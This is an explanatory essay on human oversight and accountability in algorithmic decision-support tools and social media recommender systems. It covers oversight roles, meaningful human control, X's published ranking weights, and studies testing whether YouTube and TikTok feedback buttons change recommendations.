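# Human control and accountability in recommender systems and algorithmic decision-support tools

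## What the systems are and what control over them means

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a particular person, such as videos on a video app, posts on a social network or products in an online shop. A decision-support tool is software that gives a score, a classification or a recommendation to someone who then makes a decision, usually about somebody else. Hospitals, employers, banks, courts and welfare offices use these tools, and a human should make the final decision in each. People use the term "human control" for both kinds of software, though the humans involved have very different roles.

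A hypothetical viewer opens a video app. The app shows her clips one after another, ordered by a model's predictions of what she will keep watching. She can scroll past a clip, press "not interested" or close the app. Nobody at the company looks at her feed before she does.

In another hypothetical case, a caseworker in a benefits office is reviewing a claim for housing support. His screen shows a fraud score of 87 out of 100 beside the claim. He can pay the claim, or hold it and start an investigation. The claimant needs the money for her rent and does not know that a score exists.

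### The parties

The woman with the feed is a user, the person for whom a recommender system selects items. The caseworker is an operator, who receives a tool's output and makes or approves the decision. The claimant is the affected person, whom the decision is about. The provider builds the software, and the deployer puts it to use. In the benefits office, the provider may be a software firm and the deployer a public agency, while a video company commonly fills both roles.

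The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, defines the operator more narrowly. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes an operator as someone with proper training and enough authority to override the system. The wider sense is more useful because it lets us ask whether operators have that training and authority. A caseworker who has had an hour's training and whose manager discourages overrides may not meet the EDPS definition, but still receives the score and signs the decision.

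In the benefits office, the caseworker can override the score, but the claimant bears the harm if he follows a wrong one. She misses her rent, and he is unaffected. The woman using the feed has some control and also bears the harm when she loses an evening to it. But she mostly controls how she uses the feed, while the company's engineers and managers control the ranking.

In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) criticises research on human oversight for focusing on the professional operator, and asks whether the person being judged still has any room to understand, question and reshape the judgment. The criticism seems fair, since a caseworker has a screen designed for him while the claimant gets a letter at best.

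### Choice, influence, understanding and answerability

"Control" can mean at least four things, and a person can easily have one without the others. The woman has a *choice* at every swipe, but only among the clips the model shows her, and however much she chooses, she may have no say in how the model picks them. Ji makes the same point about larger matters such as careers, arguing that the appearance of choice can deceive even when people have many options.

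*Influence* over the output is different. She has quite a lot of it, much of it unintended. If she watches a video of a car crash to the end, the app may well show her more crashes, whether or not she wants them. The claimant may also have influenced her own fraud score without knowing it, by moving house twice in a year.

*Understanding* the output does not necessarily bring either of these. Suppose the office sends the claimant a list of the factors behind her score. She may now see why it is 87, but the list does not change it. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) warns that explanations can make matters worse, because they may shift perceived control from the designers to the people the algorithm makes decisions about. Those people then seem responsible for a result they could hardly influence. The paper concludes that this sense of control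 is too limited to make them responsible.

A person is *answerable* if they must account for the result and take the consequences. The caseworker's name goes on the decision, however little he understood it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe badly designed oversight as an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to prevent it. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give a hypothetical example in which a lender's software proposes account freezes and other measures, and a human reviews about 300 proposals a day. An eight-hour day would leave 96 seconds for each. In their view, the lender remains accountable even when the reviewer approves a proposal, though they add that no court has yet divided responsibility in such a case.

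### In, on and over the loop

Writers usually classify human oversight by the person's position relative to the system's "loop", its cycle of taking in data and producing an output.

A human *in the loop* approves each case. The caseworker has this role, and he can catch what only the file reveals, such as that the suspicious deposit was an insurance payout. Darapaneni and colleagues name two ways this arrangement fails: rubber-stamping when the volume is high, and automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking other evidence. Even a diligent caseworker sees only one claim at a time, so he will not easily notice that the tool scores a whole district too high. If the office sends him only the high scores, he never sees the fraud that the tool missed.

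A human *on the loop* lets the system run and steps in when something looks wrong. If the agency held payments automatically, a supervisor watching the numbers would notice holds tripling overnight but would probably miss a small, steady number of wrongful ones, because nothing about them stands out. Attention also fades over long periods of watching, and frequent alerts reduce it further.

A human *over the loop* sets the aims and reviews the totals. The agency's director does this when she decides what share of claims to investigate, and the product manager does it when he decides that a feed should maximise watching time. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (2024) also considers the politicians and regulators who set the long-term goals of a public service without handling individual cases. Totals can reveal that a tool flags one group more than another,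 but they arrive too late to help a claimant who has already missed her rent. The EDPS points out that checking a sample of past decisions may also come after the harm has happened, and may miss errors outside the sample.

People in each position miss problems that people in another can see, so it makes sense to combine the positions. How well this works depends a lot on communication between them. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which people watch many cases and retrain or redesign the system, and from compliance oversight, which enforces law and contracts. One person can act in more than one layer. Their example is a radiologist who overrides a wrong output and also reports the pattern to those who can change the tool. If a caseworker overrides five wrong scores but has nobody to report them to, he corrects those five claims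 but the tool doesn't change.

Papers use these labels inconsistently. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) uses "human-in-command", a term from a 2019 EU text, for the person with ultimate authority, and associates on-the-loop supervision with low-risk systems, whereas *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) treats on-the-loop work as the proper form of human oversight in general. *Humanwashing* (2026) argues that when a regulation exempts systems in which a human plays a role, organisations have a reason to say they have a human in the loop and do nothing more.

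The same paper objects to a growing confusion between feedback loops and control loops. The video feed illustrates the difference. The woman is in a feedback loop because data on what she watches goes into the model, and the model's predictions determine what she watches next. But she only supplies data and doesn't approve or supervise anything, so a company would be wrong to describe its users as "in the loop" if it meant that they had control.

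### Tracking and tracing

A person can have a role in a system without controlling it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that a human's presence in an autonomous weapons system is not enough for meaningful control if the person's task is "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on", a phrase they quote from Horowitz and Scharre.

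Their answer starts from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, which holds that a person is responsible for an act when the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone whose phobia keeps him indoors while a neighbour needs help fails the first requirement, and someone acting under brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the machine as part of the mechanism through which people act, and turn the two requirements into conditions that a system must meet. They discuss weapons and self-driving cars, and say that their ideas apply equally to decisions by machine learning. Their examples don't include feeds or fraud scores, so the applications below go beyond their text.

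*Tracking* requires that the system respond to the relevant facts and to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. The test is counterfactual and follows Nozick's theory of knowledge in requiring that the output would have been different if the facts had been different. One example is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error by detecting snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf, so it was tracking the wrong thing despite its good results.

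If the model has learned that frequent moves go with fraud, the claimant would still have scored 87 after moving house twice, even if entirely honest. The score would then be tracking moves, not fraud. But the caseworker is also part of the system and can correct for this. If he reads the file, sees that both moves followed evictions and pays the claim, the office's decision has responded to a reason that the score could not reflect. If he just follows the score, the system fails the tracking condition even though there is a human in the loop.

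It is hard to settle whose reasons count in the case of the feed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately leave this open: the reasons may be those of designers, legislators or others along the chain. A feed built to maximise watching time responds closely to the reasons of the managers who chose that aim, and poorly to the woman's wish to be asleep by eleven. The two philosophers accept the uncomfortable consequence that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful human control over it, and is culpable for that reason. By the same logic, the feed can be under the company's control but not the user's. (The wish for more watching time seems no less a moral reason than the commander's wish for military advantage.) Whether the feed meets their condition therefore depends on a moral judgement about whose reasons are relevant, and they concede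 that people who agree on the condition can still disagree about that.

*Tracing* requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to meet two conditions. That person must be in a position to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, and to understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. In a military example, the programmers know the machine's limits but regard its use as the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the machine. The result is a responsibility gap, because nobody meets both conditions.

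This gap could easily arise in a benefits office. The provider's analysts may know that the score is unreliable for self-employed claimants but regard it as only advice, while the caseworker knows that the decision is his but thinks the score is sound. For the feed, one head of ranking who understood both the model and her own exposure to blame would be enough to close the gap. A large company may not have such a person if one team builds the predictions and another decides how much weight each one gets.

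Darapaneni and colleagues restate tracing more strictly, requiring someone who both understood the system and could influence it. Adding influence makes sense, because a manager who can only watch a system is poorly placed to take responsibility for it.

### A practical test

*Meaningful human control* (2021) calls tracking and tracing high-level design requirements, and notes that nobody had yet specified the properties needed to put them into practice across different settings. Other sources give more concrete requirements. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, require the overseer to have causal power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, found that official policies, though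 vague, tended to call for reviewers with the competence and authority to override the system, and for output those reviewers could interpret. The EDPS adds enough time for review. Together, these requirements yield a five-part test.

| The person needs | The woman with the feed | The caseworker with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Why this clip came up, and what each button changes | The evidence behind the 87, and how often such scores prove wrong |
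| Time | A pause before the next clip starts | Enough minutes to read the file |
| Competence | Knowing which setting does what | Knowing benefit law and the tool's usual mistakes |
| Authority | Permission to change the ranking as well as to skip | Freedom to disregard the score without a mark against him |
| An effect on the result | Later clips that really differ | A claim that gets paid, and a flag that does not return next month |

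Strength in one part does not make up for the lack of another. Authority and effect belong in separate rows because a person can have the right to object even when objecting changes nothing. The test also applies to a supervisor on the loop, a director over it, and the claimant when she tries to appeal.

Client advisors in Poland's public employment service had the power to override its software but could seldom use it in practice. From 2014 to 2019, the software sorted jobseekers into three categories that determined how much support each would get, and advisors were allowed to change the category. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the advisors had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and the way the software presented its results made it hard to judge whether a category suited the person. Some local managers discouraged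 or prohibited overrides.

The test leaves out motive, which Sterz and colleagues include, and Australia's Robodebt scheme suggests why that omission may matter. Between 2016 and 2019 the scheme compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff were formally required to review the notices, but many processed them without reviewing them properly, under targets that rewarded volume. In the EDPS's reading, staff had the theoretical power and the understanding to override, but lacked the intention. It seems mostly right to say that such targets take away time and authority, since a clerk who falls behind with every notice she questions is not free to question them. But a reviewer who meets all five parts of the test might still care more about the agency's budget than about the claimant. An outsider can check the five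 parts against rosters, manuals and logs, but motives leave fewer records.

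## How a feed ranks items and where the user's wishes enter

Whether pressing "not interested" changes the woman's feed depends on how the app uses that input. Most large feeds follow roughly the same steps. Software gathers a pool of candidate items, predicts how the user would react to each one, combines the predictions into a score, and then filters and re-orders the result. Some process like this is necessary because there is far more material than anyone can read. On X, formerly Twitter, people write about 400 million posts a day and each person reads only a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*.

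X is also the easiest feed to describe, because the company publishes much of its code. X released the working weights and filter rules on 13 August 2026, according to the Russian news report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026). JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* examines that code in detail, but its figures need some caution because its unnamed author read the code with the help of AI.

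### Gathering candidates

For each request, X's software collects a few thousand posts, some from accounts the user follows and others from strangers. A model called Phoenix finds the strangers' posts by representing the user and each post as a list of numbers, then retrieving the posts that look promising for her. According to JOPR, the user's list of numbers reflects both a lasting profile and her recent actions.

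A post that never enters the pool can't reach the user, however much she would have liked it. The clearest way for her to change the pool is the follow button, which directly changes whose posts enter it. She can also change it by behaving differently, but this works slowly and she doesn't see the effect.

### Predicting reactions and adding them up

A model then estimates how likely the user is to react to each candidate in various ways. Twitter's ranking used ten kinds of reaction in April 2023, including replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) note in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. JOPR counts about sixty predictions in the 2026 code, among them liking, copying the link, blocking the author and the number of seconds spent looking. The usual formula for combining them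 is:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of each reaction)

The predictions draw on *implicit signals* (behaviour the system observes, such as viewing time) and *explicit signals* (wishes the user states, such as "not interested"). The model treats explicit signals as evidence, not as instructions. When the woman presses "not interested", this helps the model predict how likely she is to press it again, and that probability is one of several terms in the formula.

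Suppose her video app uses four reactions, with weights that the company has chosen:

score = 1 × P(watch to end) + 5 × P(like) + 10 × P(share) − 20 × P("not interested")

Video A shows a car crash, which the user would rather not see but tends to watch. Video B is a guitar lesson, which she wants to see. All the numbers are invented.

| Video | P(watch to end) | P(like) | P(share) | P("not interested") | Score |
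|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, before she complains | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| A, after she complains | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.35 |

She presses "not interested" on a similar crash video, and the model triples its estimate that she would reject A. The button has worked as designed, but A loses 0.40 points and still ranks first, so she sees the crash anyway. A drops below B only if the predicted probability of rejection rises above 0.0375, the point at which its score equals B's (1.10 − 20 × 0.0375 = 0.35).

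Two other changes would have put the guitar lesson on top. If she also stopped finishing crash videos, so that A's predicted chance of a full viewing fell from 0.70 to below 0.55, her complaint would be enough. It would also be enough if the company raised the weight on "not interested" from 20 to anything above 26. She can bring about the lower viewing prediction only by resisting something she finds hard to resist, and she has no access to the weight. (Researchers have tried giving users that access: *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) presents a prototype in which people set weights on the values they want their feed to express.)

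On X, the company sets the weights. In the August 2026 configuration, a like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20, "not interested" −43.2 and a report −234. As JOPR explains, the weights multiply the predicted probability that this particular viewer will react, not the number of people who have already liked or reported the post. People who divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes were therefore mistaken. Reports are so rare that only a very large weight lets them influence the score at all.

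For the same reason, the size of the weight on "not interested" is a poor measure of the button's power. If the model predicts a 0.1% chance that a viewer will press it, the post loses about 0.043 points, which a predicted 8.6% chance of a like offsets.

Some weights are plainly choices about the service's purpose. X raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts by people who follow each other, which favours posts predicted to start a conversation between acquaintances. Such choices also change often. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, written after Twitter first released ranking code in 2023, noted that the company had already updated the published weights once.

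### Filtering and re-ordering

X adjusts the sum to get the final score. It multiplies the score of an author's second post by 0.625 and lowers the scores of later ones further, down to a minimum of a quarter of their original value. It also multiplies scores by 0.75 for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow and for replies and reposts from accounts they do. A further step replaces posts that are too similar to each other.

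A separate set of rules decides whether X can show a post at all. If the user follows the author, 26 of these rules don't apply. JOPR attributes the difference to spam classifiers that catch as much spam as possible and so also catch innocent posts, a mistake that matters more when the user has asked to see that author. X selects 50 posts and shows 35, so it has spares to replace any that the rules remove. Finally, the software may rearrange ordinary posts so that advertisements appear only beside suitable content.

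Following an account therefore affects X's pipeline more than any other explicit choice, since it changes the pool, the discount and the rules. Muting and blocking are blunter, and neither helps a user who likes an author but wants fewer of their posts about one subject.

X can store up to 750 scored posts for three minutes and reuse them when the user refreshes. Someone who presses "not interested" and refreshes at once may therefore get much the same feed, and could reasonably conclude that the button does nothing, even if it affects later feeds.

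### Why behaviour and stated wishes diverge

The woman who finishes crash videos but says she doesn't want them may be right about herself, even though her viewing could be read as showing what she really wants. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explores the possibility that people's choices in the moment are often inconsistent with what they want. It presents a mathematical model of such users on a platform that aims to maximise how much they benefit but can only observe their engagement.

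In the model, even this platform can have users who spend long sessions on it and get very little out of them. A series of changes can also raise engagement steadily until users abruptly quit. For example, the woman's app might get better at finding a next clip that she can't resist. Each improvement would keep her watching longer in the evenings, and the company would see the higher engagement as a success. Then she might suddenly delete the app.

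In the model, whether more engagement is good for users depends on how the content changed. A platform can change its content in different directions, some of which make users more engaged and happier, while others make them more engaged but less happy. Better guitar lessons might keep the woman watching and please her. Crash videos that hold back the crash until the last second might keep her watching just as long but annoy her, and viewing time alone would not distinguish the two. The model shows that this can happen without bad intent, but because it is theoretical, it can't show how common it is.

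Milli and colleagues measured the gap on Twitter in February 2023 with 806 American users. A browser extension hid each user's page while it collected the first ten tweets the engagement-based ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. They shuffled the two sets together and asked participants about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

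Participants rated the tweets chosen by the engagement-based algorithm slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings vary). Among political tweets, however, they rated the algorithm's choices 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's selection also contained more anger (0.47) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24), and it left readers feeling worse about that side (−0.17).

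These results are weaker evidence against engagement ranking than people sometimes think. Users did not dislike the ranked feed as a whole. But its advantage in satisfaction was only 0.06, which is very small given that Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the service. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users generally, and the researchers looked at each feed only once.

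In a later study of X, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 715 American users in September and October 2024 and used a language model to label the values that posts expressed, such as tradition or caring. Posts from the accounts users followed tended to match the users' own values (average correlation 0.30), but the values that the ranking amplified correlated slightly negatively with them (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

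Replies may explain part of this. People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well, and those that Democrats replied to ran slightly against their values. Presumably some people reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the reactions in the study, but X's ranking code weighted them up to 27 times as heavily as likes in the 2023 version the paper cites, and ten times as heavily in the August 2026 version.

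Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a summary of the paper by the institute that partly funded the work, claims that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. But the paper's figures for likes and reposts suggest the opposite. Its evidence on individual reactions is also limited, with 961 labelled reactions from 149 people. And people may want to see posts that don't express their deepest values, since someone who cares most about nature may still enjoy football.

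### A feed that learns from its own choices

The woman is in a feedback loop, so the app helps to produce the habits it discovers. As crash videos take more of the top places, the guitar lesson stays too low for her to see, and the model receives no evidence that she would have watched it. After a month, her history contains many crash videos and hardly any guitar videos, which seems to confirm the model's predictions.

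Epstein and colleagues propose a loop of this kind on X, in which Democrats reply to posts they object to and the ranking shows them more such posts as a result. Their findings are consistent with this, but they have not tested whether the replies cause the increase.

The loop can also affect choices that look deliberate. Milli and colleagues point out that users are more likely to follow accounts that appear in their timelines, so earlier recommendations gradually shape even a feed that shows only followed accounts in chronological order. This could help explain the results of an experiment with nearly 5,000 X users that Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026) describes. Switching on the "For You" feed appeared to move users' political opinions in a conservative direction, and the effects persisted after they went back to a chronological feed.

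A platform can weaken the loop by sometimes showing items whose appeal it doesn't yet know. X's code can lift one little-seen post from a small account to around fifteenth place in the feed. That gives new authors a chance, but it doesn't test whether a particular viewer would like something quite different.

### The case for behavioural signals

The main difficulty with asking people what they want is that they seldom say. The app automatically records how long the woman watches each clip, but she might press "not interested" only once a week and ignore every survey. Milli and colleagues note that stated preferences are harder to predict and optimise because platforms observe them far less often than engagement. A feed that relied on stated preferences alone would have almost no information about most of its users, and would probably give too much weight to the few who fill in surveys.

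Behaviour can also reveal tastes that people couldn't have named. The woman might never have asked for guitar lessons before she watched one to the end. Economists have traditionally trusted what people do over what they say, partly because survey answers may not predict behaviour.

Following users' stated wishes does not always produce a better feed either. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each participant's roughly twenty tweets by what the person said they wanted, the selection was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. The researchers caution that they had only twenty tweets to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement ranking, and that a platform with a larger pool might find civil posts from opponents that users would welcome.

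Companies can combine the two kinds of signal by surveying a small share of users, training a model to predict how everyone else would have answered, and adding that prediction to the score with its own weight. At a workshop that Milli and colleagues cite, 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that many platforms already do this and that it can improve user retention. In the woman's case, a prediction that she would say she values the guitar lesson could raise its score even if she had never filled in a survey.

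Feeds still rank items mainly by engagement, partly for commercial reasons. Advertising pays for most social media, so companies earn more when people stay longer. Regulators have begun to object. Isola (2026) reports in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA* that the European Commission's preliminary findings on TikTok list highly personalised recommendations among the features that could harm users. Companies may not lose much by giving users' stated wishes more weight. Milli and colleagues describe an experiment in which ranking hostile posts lower on Twitter did not reduce likes and shares, though they consider the evidence so far inconclusive by a wide margin.

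### What published ranking code reveals

X's releases have become more informative over 2026. The January version showed which reactions counted for or against a post but not by how much, as heise's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* pointed out. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), researchers said that version was of little use for understanding the service. The August release added the weights and many of the filters. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that it was 10 to 15 times the size of the previous release and that outside specialists reviewed the code before publication.

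Because the weights are public, anyone can see that X gives a predicted reply ten times as much weight as a predicted like, and can argue that it shouldn't. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, also said in an interview quoted by Slashdot that people outside the company can run the ranker themselves.

Running it does not reproduce anyone's feed. *What's missing*, an anonymous inventory of the August release, lists among the omissions the trained parameters of the live Phoenix model, the advertising auction, and the way X builds a user's history of actions. The parameters turn that history into probabilities. In the example of the two videos, publication at this level would disclose the 20 but not the rise from 0.01 to 0.03. The woman would learn that her complaint counts against crash videos, but not how far one press moves the prediction, which decides whether the crash stays on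 top.

X also withholds the systems that use Grok, its language model, to predict whether a post breaks the rules, saying that publication would help people evade them. A new "Under the Hood" page lets some users check whether X has attached labels that limit the reach of their posts. The page is a pilot, open to a random selection of accounts that are at least a year old and have posted at least ten times in the past month. It may help authors who suspect X of hiding their posts, but it doesn't show readers why a particular post appeared in their feed.

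Outsiders also need to know that X actually runs the code it publishes. In July 2026 Elon Musk, X's owner, promised to publish the company's entire codebase after a security review and to invite third parties to check that the live system matches it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Audits of real feeds avoid this problem because a browser extension records what people actually receive. However, these audits can't isolate the cause of what they find. Milli and colleagues showed that Twitter's ranking amplified anger, but couldn't tell which of its weights the company would have to change to stop it.

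## What happens when people use the feed controls they are given

Judging by the ranking formula, one press of "not interested" may do very little for the woman with the crash videos. To test such buttons, researchers have had volunteers and automated accounts press them thousands of times and recorded what the platform recommended next. One team found that a YouTube button prevented 11% of unwanted recommendations, and another found that the same button removed 88%. Much of the difference is probably due to what the people or programs did after pressing it.

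### What the controls act on

Some controls touch a single video and others replace the whole ranking.

| The control acts on | Examples | What the software receives | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| One item | "Not interested", dislike | Evidence that this viewer did not want this video | Everything the viewer watched before |
| A channel or topic | "Don't recommend channel", TikTok's keyword filters | A rule about a source or a subject | Similar videos from other sources, or described in other words |
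| The stored history | Removing a video from the watch history | Less evidence of past viewing | The weight of whatever the viewer watches next |
| The whole ranking | Switching to a chronological feed | A different rule for ordering posts | The accounts the user follows |

Users can check some of these controls more easily than others. If the woman blocks a channel and it comes back, she knows the block has failed. If she presses "not interested" on one crash video and sees another a week later, she can't tell whether the app discarded her feedback, gave it too little weight, or applied it only to that one video.

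### Mozilla's YouTube experiment

In 2022 Mozilla published a large experiment on YouTube's controls. Volunteers installed a browser extension called RegretsReporter, which added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos and recommendations. Mozilla randomly decided what each person's button did. In four groups, the button sent YouTube one type of feedback: a dislike, a "not interested", a "don't recommend channel" or a request to remove the video from the watch history. In a control group, the button looked the same but sent nothing. A sixth group saw no extra button, so that Mozilla could measure how often people used YouTube's own controls.

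Mozilla's *Quantitative study* covered 22,722 participants between December 2021 and June 2022. YouTube recommended about 568 million videos to them, or roughly 25,000 each. Only 6,147 participants rejected any video with the button, and they rejected about five each on average.

Mozilla paired each rejected video with the videos that YouTube later recommended to the same person, and counted a recommendation as "bad" if it was too similar to the rejected video. Twenty-four research assistants judged the similarity of 44,434 pairs. Mozilla then used their judgements to train a model that estimated similarity for the about 163 million remaining pairs. Mozilla measured each button's effect by comparing the rate of bad recommendations in that button's group with the rate in the control group.

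Mozilla's *Does this button work?* reports that "don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of bad recommendations, removal from the watch history 29%, dislike 12% and "not interested" 11%. These percentages come from research assistants' judgments of pairs, each made up of a rejected video and a later recommendation. Mozilla deliberately gave the assistants many pairs that its model had scored as likely to be bad. Across all pairs, the model estimated that the control group's rate of bad recommendations was only about 2.3%. If "don't recommend channel" cut that rate by the same 43%, about 13 of every 1,000 later recommendations would still resemble a given rejected video, compared with 23 if the user had done nothing.

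The channel button was also meant to keep out the channel itself. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* reports that about 0.4% of later recommendations in the control group came from the same channel as the rejected video, compared with about 0.1% with the button. Some of the remaining recommendations may have appeared because participants searched for the channel and watched it again. Mozilla could not rule this out but thought it unlikely to explain every case.

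A more serious objection to the similarity test is that a video can resemble a rejected one without being unwanted. In one of Mozilla's examples, a participant rejected a Fox News clip in which the presenter Tucker Carlson attacked Justin Trudeau, and YouTube later recommended a Carlson clip about transgender people. The participant might have been tired of Carlson, of Fox News or only of Trudeau, and pressing a button once doesn't show which. Mozilla concedes that a single rejection perhaps should not suppress a whole topic, and that people's later viewing may have justified some of the similar recommendations. Because Mozilla assigned the buttons at random, these problems should affect all the groups about equally, so they do little to weaken the comparison between buttons. But they do make preventing 100% of "bad" recommendations the wrong target.

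### The survey and YouTube's reply

Mozilla also surveyed 2,757 people who had downloaded the extension. Among those who had used YouTube's controls, 39.3% thought their recommendations had not changed at all, 27.6% thought they had, and 23.0% gave a mixed answer, according to Mozilla's *‘Nothing changed’*. Nearly a quarter of the mixed group said their recommendations improved at first, but the unwanted videos gradually returned. One person had reduced music theory videos from half of the homepage to about a sixth and was still rejecting them.

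Many respondents had stopped relying on the buttons and instead tried to control what YouTube could learn from their activity. They logged out before watching something, opened separate accounts, or searched for subjects they wanted to see recommended. These tactics gave them some influence over the feed, but some respondents also avoided videos they wanted to watch because they feared that watching one would bring dozens more like it.

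In a statement that appears in The Hill's *Dislike button has little impact on YouTube recommendations*, YouTube spokeswoman Elena Hernandez replied that users could block a video or a channel, but that the controls did not filter out entire topics or viewpoints because this could create echo chambers. She also said that Mozilla had not taken into account how YouTube's systems work. Her reply is partly fair, since Mozilla counted similar videos from other channels as failures even though YouTube had never promised to remove them. But it doesn't explain why blocked channels sometimes returned, and the concern about echo chambers hardly applies to someone who wants to stop seeing war footage.

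The volunteers were not typical YouTube users. Tubefilter (2022) pointed out that they had to download a browser extension to take part, and people who already felt powerless were probably keener to install it and fill in the survey. This matters less for the experiment, which compared equally frustrated people using different buttons, although YouTube might respond differently to less determined users. A browser extension also can't record what people watch in the phone app, and that viewing may have changed the same recommendations. Tubefilter also noted that Mozilla's browser competes with Google's Chrome, which is a reason to check Mozilla's method but not evidence that it is flawed.

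### Test accounts on YouTube and TikTok

Automated test accounts, which researchers call sock puppets, avoid the variation in real users' behaviour. For *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) ran 139 of them in August 2022. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four subjects, such as antitheism or right-wing politics, then used a single method up to 40 times to try to remove that subject from its recommendations. The researchers recorded the top ten recommendations on the homepage and the top ten beside a video.

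| Control | Bad recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Average fall in the subject's share of the homepage (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% | 49% |
| Removal from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike | 12% | 45% for a video already watched, 30% for a recommended one |
| "Not interested" | 11% | 88% |

"Not interested" moved from last place to first. It cut antitheism's share of the homepage from 42% to 2%. Blocking channels worked less well by this measure because the accounts kept getting videos on the same subject from channels they hadn't blocked. No method had a significant effect on the recommendations beside a video.

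The test accounts repeatedly pressed the button on one subject and did nothing else, while Mozilla's volunteers rejected about five videos each, on any subject, and otherwise used YouTube as they liked. Mozilla also counted recommendations beside videos, where both teams found the controls less effective. The 88% is therefore better read as the button's effect under nearly ideal conditions, and the 11% as its effect in everyday use. The figures for each subject are also uncertain, since each is based on five accounts and 50 recommendations.

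In a newer study, *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a user's resolve fails. They ran automated accounts in TikTok's mobile app and found a way to copy an account's viewing history onto new accounts, so they could make accounts with the same history behave differently. They first had accounts show an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting by watching every video on the subject and skipping the rest. Within 200 videos, betting clips made up 44.5% of the feed in the betting test, compared with 1.5% for an account that skipped everything.

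In a first test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the next videos shown to accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that pressed "not interested". The last figure was not statistically distinguishable from the level for an account with no history. Across 15 longer runs, pressing the button worked better than skipping in ten and about equally well in five.

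Some accounts then stopped rejecting the subject and started watching it again. Kaplan and colleagues counted a "relapse" when one of these accounts received significantly more of the subject than a twin account that kept rejecting it. Relapses occurred in 11 of the 15 runs where accounts had skipped the subject, and in five of the 15 where they had used the "not interested" button. The button therefore gave some lasting protection, but watching the subject again could override it.

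Whether that is a fault depends on why the person started watching again. Someone who has regained a taste for cooking would want the app to recommend cooking videos again. Someone trying to give up betting might have pressed the button because she expected to weaken, and a control that fades after she watches two or three betting clips is of little use to her. The software cannot distinguish between these two people unless it lets users specify that a rejection should stand regardless of what they watch later.

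The test accounts were also unusual because they rejected every video on the subject across 200 consecutive videos and had no other interests for the feed to serve instead. Kaplan and colleagues accept that a button can have a statistically clear effect and still disappoint the people who use it.

Audits of this kind can also fail without the auditors noticing. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) describes test accounts that had apparently liked videos and followed creators, but its researchers found most of these actions missing when they checked the accounts afterwards. TikTok also banned 20 of the accounts during or after the study. Actions also went missing from ordinary accounts when people used only the website, while those taken in the mobile app appeared as expected. An auditor who pressed buttons on the website could therefore conclude that the buttons had no effect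 when TikTok had never recorded the presses.

### Instagram's editable list of interests

Instagram now has a "Your Algorithm" page, which works more like an instruction. It shows users a list of interests that a language model has inferred from their activity and lets them add or remove entries. Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues (2026), who work at Instagram's owner, Meta, describe the system behind it in *CLEAR*.

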